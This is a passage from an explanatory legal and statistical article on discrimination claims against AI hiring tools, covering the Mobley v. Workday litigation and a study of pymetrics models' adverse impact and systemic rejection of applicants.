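- Lowering the cutoff for everyone after seeing the results. Connecticut apparently did this in *Teal*, where it set the pass mark at 65 after Black candidates had averaged lower scores. After *Ricci*, a candidate who lost a place because of such a change could sue.
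- Adding points or using a lower cutoff for one racial group, which the 1991 ban forbids outright.

The Office of Legal Counsel would go further than *Ricci* and treat even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. On that reasoning, choosing the less discriminatory of two models could itself be unlawful. But the third step of Title VII makes an employer liable for refusing a suitable alternative, and the Office's own opinion accepts that such a refusal can be evidence of discrimination. Congress is very unlikely to have meant to forbid employers from adopting that alternative. The employer's best protection is to choose the model before anyone applies, use it identically for every applicant, and keep the evidence that it predicts performance at least as well as the model it replaced.

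## Mobley v. Workday: whether a vendor's software is one policy

An employer that buys a biased model is responsible for it. *Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the vendor is responsible too, and whether applicants rejected by hundreds of unrelated employers can sue the vendor together because they all applied through its software. The case began in federal court in San Francisco in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin has since ruled on what the plaintiffs may argue and whom they may notify, but no court has found that Workday's software discriminates.

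### A hundred applications and no job

Workday's customers use its software to collect and process job applications on their own websites. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs this way since 2017 without getting one. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) recounts some of these attempts. While working as a contractor at Hewlett Packard, Mobley applied for a job there whose requirements allegedly matched those of his existing role, and he received a rejection the next month. He applied to Unum at 12:55 one morning and had a rejection by 1:50. His résumé listed his 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. Mobley says software could work out his race and approximate age from such details.

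Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. He alleged intentional discrimination based on race and age, and disparate impact based on race, age and disability. Some employers had required assessments and personality tests, and he said people with depression and anxiety were likely to do worse on them.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it did not show that Workday was the kind of business the statutes cover, or identify a practice that caused a disparity. He filed a fuller version a month later, and the EEOC submitted a brief supporting him, as Seyfarth notes.

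### Workday as the employers' agent

The federal statutes apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. In July 2024 Lin ruled that Workday could count as an employer, because Title VII, the age statute and the Americans with Disabilities Act all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Other federal courts had already applied this definition to outside companies that took over an employer's traditional functions. In *Spirt v. Teachers Insurance and Annuity Association* (1982), the Second Circuit held a pension administrator liable for using mortality tables that gave men higher payments. Lin saw no reason the administrator should escape liability if it had instead sold the employer software that made the same calculations.

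Workday replied that the word "agent" only makes employers responsible for what their agents do. It relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit refused to hold individual supervisors personally liable. Lin held that Workday had raised this argument too late and that the argument was wrong anyway. *Miller* protected employees of limited means whom their employer could easily discipline, and neither description fits Workday.

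At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who didn't know would not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor weren't liable either, no one would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

This argument is persuasive for intentional discrimination. The gap is smaller for disparate impact, which does not depend on what the employer knew, so the reasons for holding the vendor liable there are mostly practical. A rejected applicant may not know which employers used the tool, and only the vendor can correct it for every employer.

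Lin limited vendor liability by contrasting Workday's tools with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and rejects everyone over 40, the company that makes the spreadsheet is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. A vendor that only carries out an employer's own rule, such as the age limit that iTutorGroup allegedly coded, would not be the employer's agent, just as the spreadsheet's maker is not.

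Mobley lost on other points. Lin ruled that Workday is not an employment agency, because it does not find candidates for employers, and Mobley had found the vacancies himself. She also dismissed his intentional discrimination claims. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about its tools' effects, but *Feeney* and Ninth Circuit precedent require more than awareness. He may ask to restore these claims if evidence of intent emerges.

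### What a hundred rejections can prove

The disparate impact claim survived. Lin accepted that the tools vary with customers' preferences, but found it plausible that they share a "common component" that discriminates. She relied heavily on the number of rejections. Citing *Teamsters*, she compared Mobley's record to that of 100 qualified applicants with his traits who were all rejected by one employer.

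The comparison is fair in a complaint, which only has to be plausible. But it is weak evidence of disparate impact, because all 100 applications came from one man. Anything else unusual about his résumé also went to every employer and could explain the rejections.

Long runs of rejection are also common. If qualified applicants have a 2% chance of an interview each time they apply, and the results are independent, about 13% of them will get no interview in 100 applications. With a 1% chance, the figure is 37%. If the same model scores every application, the results are not independent, and being rejected every time becomes more likely even when the cause has nothing to do with race or age.

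The rejection at 1:50 a.m. is better evidence, but it shows only that a computer sent the message. An employer can set its own automatic rule, such as rejecting anyone who lacks a required licence. Workday would not be liable for such a rule under the spreadsheet comparison.

### The "unified policy" in the May 2025 order

Mobley asked to bring the age claim as a collective action in *Plaintiff Derek Mobley's Notice of Motion and Motion for Conditional Certification* (February 2025). Four other applicants over 40 supported him. Each had sent hundreds of applications through Workday with almost no success. Lin agreed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), which allowed the plaintiffs to notify other people and invite them to join.

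Members of a collective must be "similarly situated", which the Ninth Circuit interprets to mean that they share a legal or factual issue that could help resolve their claims. Lin found that issue in a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". The question of whether the system has a disparate impact on people over 40 would have the same answer for every member. She cited *Stockwell* and the biased-test passage quoted in *Dukes* as support.

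Workday objected that it does not recommend anyone. Its Candidate Skills Match feature compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The employer decides what to do next. Lin replied that a "low" score could amount to a refusal to recommend, and that software can take part in a decision without making the final rejection.

Workday also pointed out that employers can switch its AI features on or off. Lin answered this through the definition of the collective, which covers people aged 40 or over who applied from 24 September 2020 onwards and met three conditions:

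- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or Workday rejected them automatically.

Anyone whom an employer screened out using only its own criteria is therefore excluded. Lin repeated the spreadsheet comparison to explain why.

The definition makes the policy look more uniform than the evidence had shown. It leaves out everyone the AI did not assess, but it doesn't establish that the same AI assessed everyone else. Lin told the parties to work out which scores count as a recommendation. She also allowed Workday to argue later, with evidence, that its system does not operate in a unified way.

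The members' differing qualifications did not matter at this point either. Workday wanted to limit the collective to people who met the minimum requirements for every job they sought and never succeeded in an application. Lin held that a disparate impact claim does not require proof of each person's qualifications at the outset, because the injury is having to compete on unequal terms. An unqualified applicant who plans to apply again could seek an order to change the software, though perhaps not damages. She suggested that a trial could first decide liability and any such order for everyone, then monetary relief for each person, much as in the two stages of *Teamsters*.

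### Ellis v. Costco and the differences among employers

Workday's strongest objection was that the effect of some AI features might depend on the employer. The plaintiffs alleged that one tool, the Workday Assessment Connector, learned from a company's existing staff. If so, Workday argued, its effect would vary with who already worked there. (Workday's lawyers also said that this tool only connects employers to other companies' AI, but they offered no evidence for that.)

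Lin replied that in nearly every large disparate impact case, the policy does more harm in some parts of an organisation than in others. Her example was *Ellis v. Costco Wholesale Corp.* (2012), a sex discrimination case about promotions. Costco's expert wanted to examine each region separately and noted that some showed no sign of discrimination. The *Ellis* court was not persuaded, partly because Costco's promotion practices came from the top of the company, which supported a nationwide analysis. Lin held that, by the same logic, the plaintiffs could try to prove the net effect of Workday's system across all employers.

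One weakness of the comparison is that Costco's regions had one management, whereas Workday's customers are separate companies connected only by the software. If every customer uses the same model, that connection is enough to establish a single policy. If a tool learns from each company's staff, the customers share a method of building models, but each has a different model. Lin thought common evidence could show how much of any disparity came from employers' preferences and how much from Workday's algorithms. That justifies notifying people about the lawsuit, but the evidence might show that there is no single policy.

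Combining different employers also creates a statistical problem. Suppose a tool recommends the same percentage of older and younger applicants at each of two companies, but older people apply mostly to the stricter one:

| | Aged 40 or over, recommended | Under 40, recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Company B | 100 of 200 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
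| Both together | 200 of 1,200 (17%) | 520 of 1,200 (43%) |

The combined impact ratio is 0.38, although neither company's results disadvantage older applicants. An expert can avoid this error by comparing older and younger applicants for the same vacancy, then averaging the gaps across vacancies. This keeps the advantage of a large sample without treating a difference between employers as a difference between age groups.

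### How lenient the first stage is

Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the test that Mobley had passed a "low bar". At this preliminary stage, a judge looks mainly at the complaint and asks whether it is plausible that the members are similarly situated. Passing the test only means that other people receive notice of the case. After the parties have exchanged evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to break up the collective, and the judge then examines the evidence much more strictly.

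Workday wanted the plaintiffs to prove more at the first stage because the parties had already exchanged some evidence. Lin refused, writing that judges could not consistently adjust the burden to the amount of evidence exchanged, and that companies would have a reason to withhold important documents until after the ruling.

Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, so notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that allegedly widespread discrimination is no reason to deny notice to the people affected. The 1.1 billion included applications that no AI had scored. By November 2026, just over 15,000 people had joined the case.

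### HiredScore and the three features

The collective soon grew to cover software that Workday had not owned when Mobley sued. Workday bought a company called HiredScore in April 2024, according to PPC Land, and with it two AI features:

| Feature | Original developer | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate Skills Match | Workday | Compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting |
| Spotlight | HiredScore | Measures how well an application fits a vacancy |
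| Fetch | HiredScore | Finds current employees and past applicants who might suit another vacancy |

Workday argued that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms. On 29 July 2025, Lin ruled that the collective includes people whose applications the HiredScore features had scored, sorted, ranked or screened, and ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled those features, as HR Dive reported. She left Workday's objections for the later stage. In December she approved a plan to notify potential members.

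Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight assess people who applied for a particular job, while Fetch can bring someone back into consideration for another role. Anyone Fetch does not find receives no rejection and may never know the vacancy existed. A disparity in whom Fetch finds would still matter, but an expert would have to measure it among everyone in the employer's files rather than among the applicants for one job.

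### Whether the age statute protects applicants

All the federal age claims in the case depend on whether job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the age statute. Courts have disagreed on this. The statute plainly bars an employer from refusing to hire someone because of age. But disparate impact claims rest on a different paragraph, which bars an employer from acting to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of age. The equivalent paragraph of Title VII covers applicants as well as employees.

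Two federal appeals courts have concluded that the age statute's paragraph protects only people who already work for the employer. In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2016), the Eleventh Circuit ruled against a 49-year-old who had applied for a sales job. Under the company's guidelines, reviewers were to look for people two or three years out of college. In *Kleber v. CareFusion Corp.* (2019), the Seventh Circuit ruled against a 58-year-old lawyer who had applied for a post that specified no more than seven years' experience. Both courts emphasised the paragraph's later reference to a person's "status as an employee".

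Supporters of the broader reading point to the words "any individual" and to *Griggs*. When the Supreme Court decided *Griggs* in 1971, the corresponding paragraph of Title VII did not mention applicants either, yet the Court spoke of hiring requirements as well as transfers. Congress added applicants to Title VII the next year, which supporters read as only confirming what the Court had meant. Opponents answer that the workers in *Griggs* were already employees, and that Congress changed Title VII but left the age statute alone.

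The narrow reading fits the grammar better, but it produces an odd result. An employee seeking another post at the same company could challenge a screening rule, while an outsider rejected under the same rule could not. The narrow reading would also exempt most of what a hiring model does, because most of the people it scores are usually outsiders.

Lin has twice taken the broader view. In a footnote to the July 2024 order, she agreed with *Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers* (2017), a decision of the same district court. Workday challenged that view again in January 2026, arguing that Congress had considered bills to cover applicants but had not passed them. It also argued that *Rabin* was no longer valid after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court stopped requiring judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

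Lin rejected both arguments on 6 March 2026, as HR Dive reported. The Supreme Court had discounted similar arguments about failed bills, and *Rabin* had not depended on deferring to an agency. Lin also found persuasive the EEOC's longstanding view that applicants are covered. As HRExaminer's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* explains, courts no longer always have to defer to an agency's view, but they may still agree with it.

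Workday then asked to appeal the question immediately to the Ninth Circuit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused in July 2026 because an appeal at that point would not advance the case. The plaintiffs could therefore win at trial and still lose the federal age claim on appeal. Their race, sex and disability claims do not carry this risk, because Title VII and the disability statute expressly cover applicants.

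### Discovery and the California claims in 2026

The plaintiffs' request for class certification was due on 16 January 2026. A week earlier, their lawyers asked for another six months, saying Workday's late or incomplete documents had forced them to postpone "virtually all depositions", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026). Judge Lin said the evidence indicated that the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", and questioned whether they could handle a class action. Her criticism could affect the decision on certification, because Rule 23 requires a class to have lawyers who will represent it adequately.

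In May the plaintiffs failed to obtain Workday's bias tests because Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected the data, which Workday's lawyers had curated (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The plaintiffs therefore have to measure any disparity themselves. The ruling also limits Workday, because a company normally cannot rely on the favourable parts of privileged evidence while keeping the rest secret.

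The plaintiffs did better with their claims under California's civil rights statute. Workday argued that the statute did not apply. Lin called this argument "odd" at a hearing in June because it seemed to expose a California company to the laws of every other state instead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she let the claims proceed on 22 June because Workday allegedly designs, develops and operates the tools from its California headquarters. HR Dive reported that Workday had not disputed where it ran the tools.

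This reasoning ties the claims to the place where Workday runs the software, which is the same for every applicant. It may let some people outside California rely on the state's law. It could also allow age claims to continue if the Ninth Circuit rules that the federal statute does not protect applicants.

The June ruling also revived a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma. Lin had dismissed it in March because the complaint did not explain how the software disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. The amended complaint alleged that the tools used gaps in employment, medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. Workday says its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify protected characteristics, but this does not address the claim that career gaps serve as a proxy for illness.

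### The class motion and Workday's reply

The plaintiffs have now also asked for class certification, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* from Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026). Their proposed nationwide classes cover race, sex, age and disability. The plaintiffs treat the use of automated screening in place of individual human review as one policy. According to the law firm Maynard Nexsen, they allege that bias can enter through the training data, the choice and weighting of inputs, the model's objective and the criteria for a good "fit".

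Workday responded on 10 November 2026 by opposing the proposed classes (ECF 449 on the court's docket) and asking Lin to break up the age collective (ECF 450). Bot Mutiny's blog post *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It said the classes would include millions of applicants for thousands of vacancies at hundreds of employers over six years.

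Some of Workday's arguments, if correct, show that the applicants do not belong in one group. Workday says that two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. These differences seriously challenge the idea of a single "AI recommendation system", but they are less of an obstacle to separate classes for Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight, since each feature may have applied the same rule to everyone it scored.

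Whether applicants took the same test depends on what customers can change. An expert could submit the same résumés and job posting under several customers' settings. If the scores match, the customers are using one test. If a customer's settings can reverse the order of the candidates, its applicants probably took a different test from everyone else.

Workday also argues that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court could judge only job by job whether Workday acted as an employer's agent. This is probably its best argument against the classes. Under the 2024 ruling, Workday's liability depends on whether employers delegated part of the hiring decision to its tools. A company that interviews only people with a "strong" match has arguably done so, while one whose recruiters ignore the scores has not. In May 2025 Lin held that the weight employers gave the scores did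 not prevent a preliminary collective. But the classes seeking money must satisfy the stricter rule that common questions predominate. Records showing that most recruiters followed the scores would help the plaintiffs.

### The missing evidence about age and causation

Workday says "there is no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the age collective. The plaintiffs' declarations mention 112 employers that had enabled one of the challenged features and nearly 500 that had not. If those figures are right, more than four in five of these employers could not have used the features against these applicants. The hundred rejections that helped Mobley's complaint survive would then be much weaker evidence about Workday's AI than they appeared to be in 2024.

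The lack of evidence may partly reflect limits on what the plaintiffs have been able to obtain. Workday acknowledged in 2025 that it could see which customers had enabled AI features and, with the customer's consent, look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score. But the plaintiffs must prove their case, and the collective as Lin defined it excludes anyone whose application was not scored by AI.

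Workday says the declarations also describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at both sets of employers, and presents this as evidence that the features made no difference. The comparison is too crude to show that, because most applications fail everywhere. Suppose a feature cut an older applicant's chance of an interview from 4% to 2%. An applicant who applied once to each of the 112 employers would get about two interviews on average instead of about four, and a written account of mostly rejections would read much the same. A better test would compare older and younger applicants at the same employer before and after it switched the feature on.

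That comparison requires applicants' ages, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain none, so their expert did not analyse age. The members of the collective know their birth dates, but they are all 40 or over, and measuring a disparity also requires data on younger applicants. In 2025 Lin expected that graduation years or work histories could often stand in for age.

Such estimates tend to understate disparities. Suppose a tool recommends 30% of older applicants and 40% of younger ones, an impact ratio of 0.75. If the groups are equal in size and graduation years put one person in five in the wrong group, the measured rates will be 32% and 38%. The impact ratio rises to 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule.

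The plaintiffs' expert also declined to give an opinion on causation, according to Workday. This is a serious gap, but not obviously a reason to separate the applicants. Lin wrote in 2025 that if Mobley could not prove a disparate impact, the failure would be common to the whole collective. On that reasoning, missing evidence on age or causation could mean Workday wins against everyone at once. Workday can reply that *Dukes* requires evidence of a common question before a court certifies a class, and that the plaintiffs have not shown how they would answer that question.

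Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She could choose an option between one nationwide group and thousands of individual lawsuits, such as certifying a class of people whom Spotlight scored at employers that used similar settings and relied on the results. That class would be much smaller than the ones the plaintiffs want, but its members could more credibly say they had all taken the same test.

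## The pymetrics data: one vendor's models across 156 employers

The plaintiffs in *Mobley* still lack data on how Workday's features scored different groups at different employers. Bommasani and colleagues obtained such data from another vendor, pymetrics. They analysed its records from December 2018 to December 2022, under an agreement that let the company remove confidential information but not veto the findings.

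The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Half the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion. Most of the work was white-collar, though jobs for labourers and material movers drew about an eighth of the applications. One model could serve several positions, and the records include 555 models. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants.

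### Pooled and per-position results

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published selection rates for all its clients' applicants combined, and had found no gap large enough to fail the four-fifths rule. Bommasani's team got the same result when they pooled the data. They then tested each position separately and found adverse impact against Black applicants at about one position in ten:

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Ratio to the white rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
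|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

An invented example shows how pooling can hide a disparity. Suppose a vendor has built models for four jobs, and 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply for each:

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
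|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 600 | 360 | 0.60 |
| Cashier | 600 | 600 | 1.00 |
| Driver | 600 | 600 | 1.00 |
| Warehouse worker | 600 | 600 | 1.00 |
| All four jobs | 2,400 of 4,000 (60%) | 2,160 of 4,000 (54%) | 0.90 |

The analyst model fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, and the gap is almost 11 standard deviations. The vendor's total passes only because it includes the other three models. But a fair cashier model doesn't help a Black applicant for the analyst job.

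Disparities can also cancel each other out. Bommasani and colleagues imagine a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. It could recommend equal numbers of men and women overall while excluding each sex from one profession.

The Uniform Guidelines measure adverse impact job by job, and their drafters had a single employer in mind. A pooled figure for 156 employers describes the vendor's business as a whole, not a particular practice that an applicant could challenge. (New York City's audit rules allow similar pooling.)

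It would still make sense to pool positions that use the same model, because their applicants have taken the same test. An expert could measure the gap within each position and average the results for that model. This would also include positions with too few applicants to test on their own. Fewer than half of the 1,746 positions had enough applicants of known race to test for adverse impact on Black applicants.

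Passing the four-fifths rule would not necessarily protect the pooled result in court either. With roughly 155,000 applications from Black people and 640,000 from white people, a gap of 5.8 percentage points is about 41 standard deviations, far more than *Jones* requires. But that figure is a poor guide to bias, because pooling can create a gap as well as hide one if the groups apply for different jobs, as in the Workday example of a strict company and a lenient one.

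### The size of the disparities

At the 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, the gaps were mostly large. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the rate of the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 of the 39,986 applications from Black applicants, which implies an average gap of about 29 percentage points. A court that follows *Waisome* and asks whether a gap is big enough to matter would easily find that one of that size is.

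The equivalent shortfall for Asian applicants was 29,320 applications, the largest of any racial group according to *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026). The count is the largest because Asian applicants sent about five times as many applications as Black applicants. The shortfall was 7.5% of all applications from Black applicants, compared with 3.8% of those from Asian applicants.

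The 82 positions make up 10.6% of those tested but received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. Statistical significance tests detect disparities more easily at positions with many applicants, so the positions they flag will tend to be large. The 25.9% share therefore does not necessarily mean that Black applicants were drawn to the worst models.

Chance is unlikely to explain the overall result. Of the 136 positions that showed adverse impact on Black applicants, 82 still did after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The same method found adverse impact on white applicants in only four positions.

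The average impact ratio for Black applicants, 0.84 across positions, is weaker evidence. The study compares each group with whichever group did best at that position, and a group may do best partly by chance. If four groups of 100 applicants all had a true selection rate of 55%, the average impact ratio would still be about 0.92.

Adverse impact on Black applicants varied by occupation, appearing in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions, compared with 3.1% of sales positions. Combining positions by occupation hid most of the adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering still fell below 0.8, for both Black and Asian applicants, and it had at most ten positions with enough data for either group.

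The study found adverse impact on women at only 17 positions and on men at one. When it divided applicants by both race and sex, 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Part of the increase comes from comparing each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, since that rate will usually be higher among eight groups than among four.

These disparities appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove them before releasing a model. In an earlier study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers examined seven of its models and found that the company did build a constraint against such disparities into their training. The later gaps may have arisen because the people in the development data differed from those who applied. An employer therefore needs to check a model again after it has assessed real applicants.

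### How to measure systemic rejection

A position-by-position test cannot show whether the same people keep failing. For that, the researchers followed individuals from one application to the next. They counted a person as systemically rejected if pymetrics models recommended that person for none of the positions he or she had applied to. For people who applied to k positions:

observed rate = people recommended for none of the k positions ÷ people who applied to k positions

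Some people will fail everywhere by bad luck, so the observed rate needs a baseline. If the decisions were independent, the chance that one person would fail everywhere would be:

baseline = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

Here s₁ is the selection rate at the first position, s₂ the rate at the second, and so on. With selection rates of 50%, 60% and 70%, the baseline is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. This is also the chance that three strangers, each applying for one of the positions, would all be rejected. The researchers calculated the baseline for each person's actual choice of positions and averaged the results.

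The observed rate was significantly above the baseline for every number of applications. Of the 35,712 people who applied for exactly four positions, 10% failed at all four. Independent decisions at the average rejection rate of 41.8% would have produced about 3%. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% failed at all ten, compared with about one in 6,000 by the same rough calculation.

The figure for ten applications, which has attracted attention, represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied that often. The result for four applications is much more reliable because it covers roughly 3,600 people. Most applicants are in neither group, because 84% applied for only one pymetrics position.

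The researchers found 42 models that were each used for positions at more than one company, linking 142 of about 12,000 possible pairs of employers. An applicant to both companies in such a pair would receive the same score twice, probably without knowing it. But very few people applied to both, so most of the repeated rejection came from different models that tended to produce the same result. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused the results, so models that gave similar weight to the same habits of play would reject the same people.

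Separate employers can agree about who is a weak candidate, so repeated rejection alone does not show that a shared vendor is to blame. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and have an 80% chance of being selected by any given employer, while the other half are weak and have a 20% chance. Every employer makes its own judgement, and the overall selection rate is 50%. The baseline for four applications is about 6%, but about 21% of applicants will be rejected all four times, nearly all of them weak candidates. To attribute the excess to the vendor, the researchers needed to know how often applicants are rejected everywhere when employers do not share a vendor.

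### The contrast with a field experiment

The comparison comes from a large experiment on American employers. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies between October 2019 and April 2021. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, in different counties, and randomly gave applicants distinctively Black or white names. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days.

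A Black name reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The implied impact ratio is about 0.92, so the companies as a group would pass the four-fifths rule, much like the pymetrics models in the pooled data. As in the pymetrics data, results varied widely around the average. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The economists identified 23 companies as discriminating and expected no more than about 5% of those findings to be false.

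Bommasani and colleagues reused these data to measure systemic rejection, and found that independent decisions predicted it well:

| Applications | Fictitious applicants | Baseline | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |

They concluded that the excess in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of centralised scoring, but acknowledge that the samples differ in other ways. The experiment covered only entry-level American jobs and recorded calls from employers, whereas pymetrics scored people around the world for jobs up to director level. Pymetrics also recommended about half of its applicants, while employers called back a quarter of the fictitious ones, but adjusting for each position's selection rate removes this difference.

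A more serious problem is that the experiment used invented applicants. Its designers made their résumés equally appealing, so that any difference in treatment would come from names and a few other traits. Bommasani's team then treated résumés with the same name and traits as one person. These "people" lacked the mix of strong and weak candidates that produced repeated rejection in the example above, so the baseline was likely to fit whether or not employers shared a vendor. Real applicants to 108 separate companies might well have failed everywhere more often than the baseline predicts.

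The contrast is therefore weak evidence that a shared vendor caused the excess. A better comparison would follow real people who applied both to employers that shared a vendor and to employers that did not.

Of the 108 companies in the experiment, 83 used a hiring website run by an outside provider, but Kline and colleagues found that the provider made little difference to the racial gap. The gap varied much more between companies (a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points) than between providers (0.6 points). Companies that required cognitive and personality tests did not have significantly different gaps from those that did not.

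This is consistent with the pymetrics results, because the experiment measured how employers reacted to names, which is disparate treatment, and the pymetrics models did not use names. Companies where a few central offices contacted all the applicants also had much smaller racial gaps, perhaps because rules had replaced individual managers' judgement. Centralised hiring may therefore reduce disparate treatment even if it relies on a model whose scores have a disparate impact.

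### Would more applications have helped?

A person who fails the screening for four positions might have passed it for others. Because the models always give the same score to the same features, the researchers could test this in a way that is impossible with human interviewers. They sampled 1,000 applicants and asked pymetrics to score them with 495 models, including models for jobs the applicants had never applied for. They obtained results for 939 of the applicants.

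No one in the sample was rejected by every model. Even the least successful person was recommended by 52 models, about 11% of them. But nobody applies for every job in every city, so the researchers also ran a more realistic version of the analysis. For each person, they considered only models that had scored at least one applicant in common with a model that had scored that person. This raised the average number of available models per person from 1.23 to 145.

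They then drew models at random from each person's list. It took 25 models for the share of people who failed every time to fall below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. The exact figure of 25 depends on very few people, since 0.1% of 939 is less than one person. The slower decline is more informative.

In this simulation, the shared vendor made persistence less effective, but applicants could still succeed. Since a recommendation only keeps an application under consideration, someone who wants an interview would need to submit even more applications. The simulation also held each person's game results fixed, whereas a real applicant who played again after 330 days could receive different scores.

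### Gaps in the records

The study covers one vendor, which agreed to share its data, and other vendors may have better or worse records. Pymetrics' games also differ from tools that read résumés. The company changed hands in August 2022 and now belongs to the assessment company Harver, according to General. In *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection*, a summary of the research, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues note that developers are building newer tools on language models and agents. The results are evidence of what one vendor's models did between 2018 and 2022 and don't provide an estimate for the tools employers use now.

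Location, like race, was missing for more than half of the applicants. Only 16% of applicants were recorded as living in the United States, and the most common city was London. US law probably does not cover many of these applications, but the study applies US racial categories and the four-fifths rule to all of them.

The records also end at the recommendation, so they do not show whom recruiters interviewed or hired, whether applicants could have done the work, or whether the scores predicted performance. The researchers point out that this matters less for one of their two main findings, adverse impact, because a claimant can establish it without proving that anyone was qualified. The other, systemic rejection, is harder to interpret, because a person rejected everywhere might be a good candidate whom similar models undervalue or someone unsuited to all the jobs.

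### Is exclusion across a whole sector wrong in itself?

Some critics object to repeated rejection even when it has nothing to do with race or sex. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, concede that a single employer generally wrongs nobody by using a silly criterion. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces chooses poorly, but the people turned away can apply elsewhere. Employers must not reject people because of their race, but they do not owe applicants an efficient selection process.

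Creel and Hellman think this changes when many employers use the same criterion. They imagine a model whose training data include a few graduates of Williams College, all of whom happened to be rated terrible employees. The model learns to reject Williams graduates. If one employer uses the model, these graduates lose one opportunity, but if most employers in a sector use it, the graduates may be unable to work in that sector.

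They argue that exclusion on that scale needs a justification, whether or not its victims belong to a protected group. A model that relies on an accident in its training data has no such justification. An accurate model has some justification because it helps employers choose good staff, but that may not be enough if the same people lose most of their opportunities. The objection becomes stronger as the model is used more widely and controls more important opportunities.

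*Algorithmic Pluralism*, which Creel co-wrote, distinguishes between how firmly a barrier blocks people and how many people and opportunities it affects. The pymetrics label was probably a firm barrier, because employers with thousands of applicants seldom looked past it. But it affected only 156 employers, and everyone in the simulation passed at least some of the models. More than 60% of the Fortune 100 used HireVue's software as of May 2023, so HireVue could affect a much larger share of the job market if its models tend to reject the same people.

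Creel and Hellman encourage governments to stop one company's algorithms from dominating a sector, but doubt this would be enough, because competing vendors may train their models on the same data and make the same mistakes. They therefore recommend choosing at random among models that perform equally well. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are highly qualified, and one model finds all of them except Juan while another finds all except Alice. If each employer's software picks one of the two models at random, both Juan and Alice will get through at some employers, and the employers will lose little or no accuracy.

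This would distribute errors more widely, but it would not remove a disparate impact that all the models share.

### The reply from a fixed number of jobs

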